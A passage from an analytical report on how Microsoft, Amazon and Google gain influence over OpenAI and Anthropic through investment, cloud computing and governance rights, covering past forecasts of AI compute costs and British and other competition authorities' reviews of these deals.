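| Approval rights | Microsoft had a veto in the old company; neither side has announced a new one | None publicly known for a cloud company |
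| Board seats | None publicly known for a cloud company | None publicly known for a cloud company |
| Supply of computing | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and others |
| Hiring the staff | Open to any rich rival; Microsoft offered to in 2023 | Open to any rich rival |

OpenAI states in *Built to benefit everyone* that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that remained after the 2025 conversion, "controls the for-profit business". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who obtained commitments from OpenAI over the conversion, said the Foundation alone could appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a critic of the conversion, describes the right to hire directors as exclusive but the right to fire them as shared.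 If other shareholders do share that right, Microsoft's 27% stake would give it some influence over removing directors, but it would need many other shareholders to agree.

The Foundation's control may be weaker in practice. Transformer reported that the two boards were virtually identical and that their members largely deferred to Altman. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. An owner with no staff, whose directors also run the company, is badly placed to overrule it. This probably leaves Altman with more power than the legal structure suggests, but it doesn't transfer any to Microsoft.

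### Microsoft's veto over "Major Decisions"

When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI's new for-profit arm was a limited partnership, in which the investors, called limited partners, supply money and leave the management to someone else, in this case the nonprofit. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, "Major Decisions" needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much they had invested. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to the partners, and any merger or dissolution.

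Microsoft had contributed 85% of the partners' capital, and consent required the approval of partners who had contributed more than 50%. Microsoft could therefore give or refuse consent alone, whatever the other investors wanted. Its share later grew, and Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that at one point the company had supplied 98% of the capital, according to GeekWire.

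Microsoft could use its 2019 veto to block a merger but not to start one. The 2019 rights also did not let it appoint a director, choose a research project or order the release of a model. Wetter said Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board.

Wetter also testified that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request. The right may still have mattered, because a lab that needs its investor's consent will usually settle the terms before it asks. This happened in the 2025 conversion. Wetter confirmed in a deposition that the approval rights covered it, so Microsoft could have made OpenAI lose SoftBank's money just by withholding approval past the year-end deadline, but it negotiated instead.

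Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low figure probably suited Microsoft, because its share of OpenAI's profits was capped, and a capped claim is a larger fraction of a less valuable company. If the claim was worth the $92 billion return that Microsoft had projected in 2023, it would be 26% of OpenAI at Goldman's value and between 52% and 75% at Morgan Stanley's. The companies settled on 32.5%. The real claim was harder to value than this, since the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, but the result still looks much closer to OpenAI's end of the range, even though Microsoft had a veto and a deadline on its side.

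### Influence through money

Microsoft's money gave it some influence over matters that the veto didn't cover. The clearest example is the $100 million revenue target that OpenAI pursued in 2022 to win the next investment. No known contract term required this, but OpenAI changed its priorities because it expected to need more money and Microsoft was the only investor likely to provide it.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale after ChatGPT's release. In mid-January 2023, as the $10 billion investment neared completion, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could wait, and asked whether Nadella had "any preference on when we do it". Nadella replied that sooner was best. OpenAI launched the $20 subscription on 1 February.

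Nadella's answer may have changed nothing, since OpenAI was short of capacity and already wanted to charge. Still, Altman was consulting an investor about the timing of a product that his own board knew rather little about. Two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on social media. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman seems to have given more attention to Microsoft, which had the money he needed, than to the board, which had legal authority over him.

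### Five days in November 2023

Ten months later, the board used its authority. On 16 November 2023, directors Toner, McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that they were dismissing Altman and wanted her to take over temporarily.

The directors told Altman of his firing at noon on Friday, Pacific time, and announced it at once. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, from the board, and he resigned within hours. Nobody had consulted Microsoft. Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. By that night the head of research and several other researchers had quit, and Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

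On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea", and that evening he forwarded him a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and would file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed".

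Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had committed to invest in the lab, because it would have to match the staff's pay and unvested shares. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

By Tuesday the bargaining had moved to who would sit on a new board. Altman sent names to Nadella, Scott and Smith, who answered by text. Nadella said no to one candidate, and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". Nadella testified in 2026 that he had opposed Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, an investor and former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the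 board.

Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with Summers, D'Angelo and the software executive Bret Taylor as directors.

GeekWire compares Microsoft's part in these exchanges to "a shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. He had a reason to play down his role, because Microsoft was a defendant. It is also hard to imagine the old directors choosing someone whom Microsoft, Altman and most of the staff opposed. But Microsoft objected unsuccessfully to one director, who it thought might decide Altman's fate. Being consulted on a shortlist gave Microsoft a lot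 of influence, though less than a veto would have.

Microsoft's threat to hire OpenAI's staff mattered more than the texts about directors. Microsoft could do this without OpenAI's consent, and the threat was credible because Microsoft had the chips, the money and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Employees had begun threatening to resign before Microsoft offered them anything, so they might have brought Altman back without its help. But the offer made leaving much less risky, because they could go together and continue the same work. Finding a new backer would have taken them weeks or months, and some would surely have gone to other labs.

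Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than seeing it go to a competitor. That sounds sincere, given the price. It also means that Microsoft was protecting an investment, so the crisis is weak evidence of how Microsoft could direct the lab in ordinary times.

Microsoft later accepted a non-voting observer's seat on the new board and gave it up in July 2024. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, had earlier joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but he left before the directors dismissed Altman.

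### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic kept its cloud investors away from the vote in a much more explicit way. It calls its governance "novel" in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and it has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
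| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

Class F and Class T each consist of a single share. The Trust has up to five members, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share elects every director the Trust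 does not pick. If most founders can't agree on how to vote it, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

The Trust can therefore choose most of the board, but according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule it, so the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. After that, the Trust would take over. Neither arrangement gives Amazon or Google control.

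Amazon and Google nonetheless own large stakes in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% when trading began in November 2026, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. All of it is Class N stock, which carries no votes unless Amazon or Google sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

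Google and Amazon both face limits on their stakes in Anthropic. A contract caps Google at 15%, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). If Google invested another $20 billion at the offer price, it would own almost exactly 15%. Amazon holds notes that it can convert into shares, but only while its stake is at or below 12%. Lichtenberg writes that Amazon chose not to waive this limit for the share offering, which suggests that Amazon could lift it. Converting all the notes would bring its stake to 23.6%.

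The two companies would not have control even if their 28% carried ordinary votes. Everyone outside the founders' company shares 49.9% of the votes, so the two would hold about 14% of the total and the founders could still outvote them. The lack of votes matters more for a future without the founders, when the single Class F share is gone and ordinary shareholders elect the directors that the Trust doesn't choose. Two suppliers with 28% of those votes could then be powerful in a company whose other shareholders are scattered.

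Google does not seem to have a role on Anthropic's board either. Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 cap table* cites court disclosures from early 2025 that Google had no board seat and no observer. Allocations sells services to private investors and is a secondary source at best, but the claim fits the design of the share classes. The full contracts are private and could contain approval rights that outsiders don't know about.

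### Suppliers that also sell the product

Amazon and Google have more influence over Anthropic's business than over its board elections. Besides renting it computing power, they and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. Lichtenberg reports that these sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. If a cloud company stopped offering Claude, some of those customers would buy it directly from Anthropic, but others would find it easier to switch to another model on the cloud they already use.

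Anthropic told investors that the arrangement gives the cloud providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". It also warned that a provider short of chips might favour other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". The warning applies to Amazon and Microsoft, which both own or plan to own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A stake in Anthropic gives them a reason to treat it well, but they also have a reason to favour OpenAI.

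Cutting off a lab would also hurt the supplier. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI, including the infrastructure to serve it, at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026. A provider that has built on that scale for one customer can delay, raise prices or demand tougher terms, but refusing service entirely would damage its investment and leave it with a lot of capacity to fill. The threat of a cutoff is believable against a small lab but much less so against OpenAI or Anthropic today.

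### When the labs went their own way

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 without asking Microsoft, which is fairly strong evidence that Microsoft did not control the lab at the time. His reinstatement shows that Microsoft had influence over what happened next.

OpenAI's use of other clouds is weaker evidence of its independence from Microsoft than it seems. Its Stargate project of January 2025 and its $38 billion contract with Amazon that November both followed changes to the Microsoft agreement, which Microsoft had accepted at OpenAI's request in return for concessions. The February 2026 deal with Amazon is a better test, because OpenAI agreed to it while Azure still had exclusive rights over the API. Microsoft hinted at a dispute and then gave way. But by then OpenAI had a second investor offering $50 billion. In 2021, when Microsoft was its only large backer, Altman offered to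 improve the terms in Microsoft's favour. OpenAI behaved very differently once it could get money elsewhere, so the number of willing investors seems to have mattered more than any contract clause.

Anthropic has often bought from its investors' rivals. It accepted Google's money and then named Amazon its primary provider, and its minimum commitment to Google is now larger than its commitment to Amazon. One would expect such choices from a lab that no investor controls, but they don't show that Anthropic defied either company, because there is no public evidence that Amazon or Google demanded that it buy differently.

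These cases all concern where a lab buys computing or who leads it, so none shows what would happen if a lab wanted to delay a profitable model for safety reasons and its suppliers objected. At OpenAI, the Delaware terms allow a committee of the nonprofit to halt a release, and directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. These rules do not prevent an investor from responding by withholding its next investment.

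### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk's case gave a court the chance to rule on Microsoft's power over OpenAI. His lawyers argued that the approval rights had given Microsoft effective control over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, meaning it had helped OpenAI's leaders break the terms of his donations. A central exhibit was a March 2018 email in which Scott wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew of the lab's commercial plans. Scott testified that he had written it as a sceptic weighing up a deal, and that the donor he had in mind was Hoffman.

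On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. According to GeekWire's *Jury finds Musk waited too long to sue OpenAI and Microsoft*, Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, relied on a September 2020 tweet in which Musk called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft". Cohen argued that the tweet showed what Musk believed at the time, yet he did not sue until 2024. The tweet thus helped keep the court from examining whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

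The verdict was only advisory, but OPB reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. GeekWire reports that the jury rejected the claim against Microsoft as too late, while Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) says that the jurors did not need to decide it after clearing OpenAI, and that the judge then dismissed it. On either account, the jury never considered the merits, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes. Nobody ruled on whether the conversion had broken a promise to donors, or on whether a veto held by an investor with 85% of the capital amounts to control.

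Musk said he would appeal. If he wins the appeal, the question at a new trial would be whether Microsoft knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach a trust. An investor can do that without controlling the company, so even a full trial might not settle how much power Microsoft has over OpenAI.

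## Could the lock-in have been foreseen?

By 2018, people at OpenAI expected leading AI research to need enormous amounts of compute and thought that a lab without a rich backer would fall behind. They were right on both points and had stated both publicly by 2019, but they did not know who the backer would be or how long the arrangement would last. Even in 2022, Microsoft's chief executive worried that OpenAI would come out ahead of his own company.

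### How much compute?

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that large clusters were worth having but "play a less important role" than ideas from talented people. By June 2017 he thought nearly the opposite. He explained that a big cluster had once let a company such as Google run many experiments at once but could not make any single experiment much faster, so a university could still compete. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of chips, and the smallest cluster a competitive lab needed had grown 10 to 100 times larger. The emails, which OpenAI published in 2024 during its dispute with Musk, show that Sutskever had a technical reason to expect rising costs.

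Public evidence of how quickly AI's use of computation was growing came in May 2018 with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). It estimated that the computation used in the largest known training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. The largest runs still used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI therefore thought it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term.

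*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) projected that the price of the largest AI experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, because experiments were growing much faster than computation was getting cheaper. Carey started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. At that pace, an experiment would cost $20 billion within about four years, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and private companies would then have to drop out. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to last another five years.

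The trend in training compute didn't last. A 2021 post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the largest training run had grown by less than one doubling in three years, when the trend implied about ten. Costs kept rising, but more slowly than the five- to eightfold a year that Carey's figures implied. They grew about a hundredfold in six to seven years, from Carey's $10 million to the nearly $1 billion that Dario Amodei gave for models in training in 2024, or about a doubling each year.

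OpenAI's founders, by contrast, underestimated the total. In July 2017 Sutskever had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Anthropic now spends nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. So anyone who followed the subject in 2019 could have known that frontier AI would become very expensive, but not whether a leading model would cost $100 million or $20 billion by 2022.

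### The need for a rich backer

OpenAI relied on donations, which would be a problem if its costs rose even half as fast as it expected, and its founders tried several solutions. In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever thought a single data centre would cost them $100 million. A month later they still believed donations could bring in hundreds of millions, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. They considered merging with Cerebras, a start-up that designs AI chips, and then considered selling digital tokens to the public. Brockman expected OpenAI to end up as a government project.

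The clearest forecast came from Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at Tesla. In a January 2018 email to Musk, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that compute would be necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. DeepMind had spent about $250 million on operations in 2016, not counting compute, and its owner Alphabet had earned about $20 billion that year. Karpathy concluded that OpenAI's funding "cannot reach the scale to seriously compete with Google".

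He was right that OpenAI needed a company behind it, but he misjudged which companies could provide that backing. He proposed Tesla, his own employer, and expected a tie to Apple or Amazon to fail because the company cultures would clash. He could see no source other than Tesla of "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade", but five years later Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI.

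By March 2018 Altman was designing an investment with capped returns for four or five large companies. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported that the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons". Altman therefore knew what a corporate backer would want in return more than a year before the Microsoft deal.

In March 2019, OpenAI said publicly that it would have to spend billions of dollars on "large-scale cloud compute", staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). In October, Vanian (2019) reported Altman's prediction that OpenAI would need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised, and compared this with the United Way, a charity that raises $4.6 billion a year. The same reasoning applied to any independent lab that wanted to keep up with Google.

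A year later, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) provided evidence from outside the company in *The De-democratization of AI*, a study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers different institutions would have published at AI conferences if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had not taken off in 2012. Large technology firms published 44 more papers per AI conference each year than estimated, the top 50 universities published 40 more, and universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the gap partly to a "compute divide".

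The elite universities kept up partly by working with companies, which probably offered compute and data in exchange for trained scientists. OpenAI had made a similar exchange with Microsoft the year before. But the paper is about universities and came out after Microsoft had licensed GPT-3, so it confirms the founders' reasoning more than it predicts anything. Ahmed and Wahed also quoted a 2019 *New York Times* article predicting that the "haves" of AI research would be mainly Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook. The first three now supply compute to the leading independent labs and own parts of them.

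### Which backer, and for how long?

Musk did not expect any backer to appear. In January 2018 he predicted that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance" without immediate action, and that December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". Microsoft invested $1 billion seven months later. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, "in addition to our own data centers". At that point OpenAI seems to have planned to rent some of its computing from Microsoft instead of Google and supply some itself.

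Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI puzzled outsiders. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, quoted Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, who called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project" and wondered why Microsoft, which already had a respected research division, needed it. Kahn noted at the time that some of the money might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. He also reported Brockman's assurance that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology. Fourteen months later, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

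Inside Microsoft, Kevin Scott came closest to foreseeing one consequence, Musk's 2024 lawsuit. When Scott learned in March 2018 that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, he wrote in an email that he couldn't imagine its donors had paid to gather researchers so that the lab could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back", according to GeekWire. Musk sued on much the same grounds. But Scott was writing only weeks after Microsoft had debated whether to keep OpenAI as a customer, and nothing in the email suggests that he expected Microsoft to be a defendant.

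In an email of 14 July 2019, about a week before the announcement, Amy Hood doubted that OpenAI's cap on profits was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Outsiders could see this too. TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million under the 100-fold cap would reach it only after earning $1 billion. The companies removed Microsoft's cap in 2025, before it had taken effect, so Hood was right. She also expected Azure revenue to far exceed any return on the investment, which hasn't happened yet. OpenAI paid Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, but Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion on paper. OpenAI has committed to spend a further $250 billion on Azure, which may still prove her right, although that would be revenue rather than profit.

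When Musk complained in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, he was fairly accurate about the situation at the time. Microsoft had exclusive cloud rights and a veto over major decisions, and the next month its executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" the lab. As a forecast, though, the complaint was too strong, because OpenAI now buys computing power from Oracle, Amazon and others, and can sell through any cloud.

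Musk and Nadella saw opposite dangers in the same partnership, less than two years apart. In April 2022, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM. He had access to every contract and was preparing to invest billions more, yet he feared that OpenAI would take most of the value.

Nadella's fear came partly true. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights but kept its stake, a licence and a share of OpenAI's revenue, capped at a total of $38 billion according to The Information. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* argues that Microsoft would have given up its exclusive licence only because it no longer needed one, now that it has its own models. But Microsoft still gets most of its AI revenue from OpenAI, so a better explanation is that it could not supply all the computing OpenAI wanted.

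### Hindsight and the surviving emails

OpenAI's account of its own history may be an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. In OpenAI (2024), the founders recalled that they realised in early 2017 how much compute AGI would take, and that they all understood they would need "billions of dollars per year". The 2017 emails contain smaller numbers. Sutskever planned to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 over the next year, spending at most $12 million on equipment and another $5 million to $6 million to run it. His $10 billion was a ceiling for the entire project. The clearest early statement of the annual figure is Musk's, from December 2018. The founders were also defending their switch to a for-profit company when they wrote the 2024 account, so a larger early estimate suited them.

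The emails are a biased sample, because Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each published the messages that helped their side, and journalists quote the ones that look prophetic. The July 2017 email that forecast hardware spending also forecast that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing theorem and chatbots would be convincing. By 2020 robots were still clumsy and no AI had proved a famous theorem, though GPT-3 could hold a passable conversation. A reader in 2017 had no way to tell that the hardware forecast deserved more trust than the one about robots.

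### The warnings of 2023

Competition authorities began issuing public warnings a few months after Microsoft's $10 billion investment. In June 2023, FTC staff wrote that a handful of firms controlling the essential inputs to generative AI might use that control to "dampen or distort competition". *FTC Sets Sights on Generative AI*, a commentary by the law firm Perkins Coie, listed exclusive dealing among the practices that could lead the agency to act. It added that such deals often stimulate competition but become a concern when they give one firm control of a critical input.

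The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed in September with *AI Foundation Models* (2023). A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. Conventus Law's *Guiding the development of AI* summarises the CMA's worry that suppliers of key inputs would use their position to entrench themselves. According to *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a law journal article, the CMA wanted successful early developers to face continuing competition, including from new entrants, and a range of developers to get key inputs on fair terms.

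Vipra and Korinek made the most specific predictions, in a paper published the same month. They expected economies of scale to push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one producer is cheaper than several, and less capable models to face intense competition. They also treated exclusive cloud contracts as a form of vertical integration, in which a supplier and its customer act almost as one company and make it harder for others to enter.

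| Warning or prediction in 2023 | Who made it | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few firms could control essential inputs | FTC staff | True of AI chips and large-scale cloud computing |
| Suppliers could use that control against other developers | FTC staff and the CMA | Not established; suppliers rationed chips but also funded independent labs |
| New entrants might not be able to challenge the leaders | CMA | Mixed; xAI and Moonshot entered, while Inflection, Adept and Character.AI gave up the race |
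| The frontier would have very few producers | Vipra and Korinek | True |
| One producer might dominate | Vipra and Korinek | Not so far; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all remain at the frontier |
| Exclusive cloud contracts would keep competitors out | Vipra and Korinek | Largely wrong; Microsoft's exclusivity ended by April 2026 |

Vipra and Korinek thought exclusive contracts would be especially valuable during a shortage, because a lab with a guaranteed supplier could get through it. That was sensible in 2023, when other developers were waiting months for chips. But OpenAI's exclusive contract with Microsoft also limited it to the capacity Microsoft could build, and once that fell short, both companies had reason to loosen the contract.

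The paper, written by people who knew the industry well, listed Alphabet, Salesforce and Zoom among the large technology companies investing in Anthropic. It missed the next big partnership, which came the same month, when Amazon promised the lab up to $4 billion.

Several producers can survive even if a single one would be cheapest, provided that demand is large enough to pay for training several similar models or someone else covers the cost for a while. Both happened, as revenue grew many times over and each big cloud company wanted a leading lab as a partner.

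The regulators' warnings are harder to judge as predictions because they used words like "may" and "could", so they can hardly turn out false. The CMA's description of a healthy market is more useful because anyone can later check the actual market against it. Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* reports that by 2024 the CMA had found "over 90 partnerships and strategic investments" and had "real concerns" about control by a small number of firms.

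### What a regulator could have done in 2019

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can change a young technology's course cheaply but doesn't know what harm the technology will cause. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

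A regulator looking at the Microsoft deal in July 2019 would have seen a minority investment of $1 billion in a lab with about 100 employees. OpenAI hoped to build AGI first, which most people doubted it could do, and then work out how to make money. The deal also looked good for competition. Kahn described it as a war chest for fighting Google, Facebook, and China's Tencent and Baidu, and Microsoft's leaders believed they were years behind Google.

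Banning exclusivity would have been risky. Microsoft had already lost interest in renting OpenAI cheap machines while the lab could leave for Amazon at any time. Without exclusive rights it might not have invested, and OpenAI had no other backer of that size. A ban would probably have left OpenAI weaker and Google stronger, the outcome Musk had feared.

A time limit would have been less risky. If a regulator had allowed exclusivity for only three years, the exclusivity would have expired in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. But OpenAI was then negotiating for $10 billion from Microsoft, so it might have agreed to another three years.

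Disclosure would have been the least burdensome measure. Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's major decisions became known in detail only years later, through court exhibits, and the FTC did not order the companies to produce their contracts until January 2024. If companies had been required to file such contracts confidentially, regulators would have had them more than four years earlier, whether or not they believed in AGI.

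Governments could also have offered compute themselves. When OpenAI updated its compute analysis in 2019, it advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research, and said it had already asked for dedicated clusters to help universities and companies test AI for safety. Ahmed and Wahed argued for a "national research cloud" the following year. A large government could easily have matched Microsoft's first $1 billion. Carey estimated that the United States could spend $200 billion on a single experiment with an effort like the one it made to build the atomic bomb. But to keep a lab like OpenAI independent, a government would also have had to match the next $2 billion in 2021 and the $10 billion after that, so a public cluster would have helped universities more than frontier labs.

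Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse, since early decisions will often be wrong. A rule following this advice could, for example, have required any AI developer spending more than $100 million a year on compute to submit its exclusive contracts for review every few years. It would have affected almost nobody in 2019. Regulators would not have needed to predict that Microsoft and OpenAI would become partners, only that independent labs would need very rich partners, which OpenAI was saying openly.

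The choice of Microsoft was at worst what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence, an outcome that people might regret but could not have predicted. The general need for backers was predictable, so failing to prepare for it was closer to a mistake. But it was a mistake only if a workable alternative existed, and nobody has shown that public compute could have kept pace.

Exclusivity was the most visible restriction in the 2019 deal between Microsoft and OpenAI, so a regulator acting then would probably have focused on it. The companies later dropped it voluntarily, but Microsoft still has its shareholding, which drew much less attention at the time.

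## What have competition authorities done about these deals?

Competition authorities in Britain, Germany and the EU examined the main deals between 2023 and 2025 and let all of them stand. In almost every case, they concluded that they had no power to review the deal as a merger, so they never decided whether it harmed competition. US officials studied the partnerships but took no action against them. In a separate case, they asked a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, then dropped the request four months later.

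### Why merger law fits these deals badly

Legislators designed merger law for takeovers, in which one company buys another and the two stop competing. An authority usually asks first whether one company has gained enough power over the other for the deal to count as a merger, then whether the companies do enough business in the country, and finally whether the deal would substantially reduce competition. If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the review ends.

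A cloud provider's power over a lab comes mostly from the lab's need for chips and money. That power can grow for years, so there may be no particular day on which the provider gained control of the lab. The lab may also have almost no sales outside the United States when it signs the deal.

The amount of power that counts differs between authorities. Under EU merger rules, the European Commission must find "a change of control on a lasting basis", as its spokesperson told Fortune (2024). Britain's CMA can start from much less. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), it distinguishes three levels:

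- Material influence: the investor can affect the company's commercial policy, for example with a veto.
- De facto control: the investor can determine that policy, even without a majority of the votes.
- Legal control: the investor has a controlling interest.

A deal counts as a merger only if it gives someone a level of control they didn't already have, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains. An investor that already has material influence can therefore invest billions more without creating a new merger, unless the money gives it de facto control. The CMA also has only four months to act once a merger is complete and the main facts are known.

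### Britain's review of Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion in OpenAI, because the AI industry was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on 1 February 2023, just after agreeing to invest another $10 billion. The CMA again decided not to investigate. It reasoned that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since July 2019, and that the new agreements hadn't changed this. By then the deadline for challenging the 2019 deal had long passed.

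Sam Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 gave the CMA a new reason to examine whether Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI had become de facto control, and it began doing so on 8 December. It concluded that Microsoft had influenced Altman's return but had not driven it, since OpenAI's executives and most of its staff had also put pressure on the board.

The CMA found stronger evidence of Microsoft's power in OpenAI's everyday commercial dealings. Microsoft's control of computing affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a software developer whose product competed with one of Microsoft's, and the collaboration did not go ahead. A deal with Apple did go ahead, apparently because Microsoft was content with it. The 2019 and 2021 agreements also gave Microsoft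 the right to appoint a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, separate from its veto over major decisions. Microsoft never used this right, and the 2023 agreements left it out.

OpenAI changed its account of Microsoft's influence during the CMA's review. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it, although Microsoft acknowledged material influence. In September 2024 OpenAI described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The CMA removed most of the details from the published text. OpenAI was then seeking more computing power and preparing to change its corporate structure, so it had a reason to stress Microsoft's power to a regulator.

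On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. The decision depended partly on the looser exclusivity terms the companies had announced six weeks earlier, which reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who said that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. Critics also pointed to the speed of the formal inquiry. The CMA's timetable in *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that it opened on 4 March and ended the next day. This is poor evidence of political pressure, because the CMA had already been collecting documents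 for 15 months. But because so much has been deleted, outsiders can't check whether a less cautious authority would have reached a different answer.

### The other British reviews

The CMA reviewed five AI deals. WilmerHale's *UK Merger Control in 2024/25* (2025) notes that Microsoft's stake in Mistral was below 1% and came with no special voting rights.

| Deal | Decision | Enough influence? | Enough UK business? | Result |
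|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | Not needed | Outside merger law |
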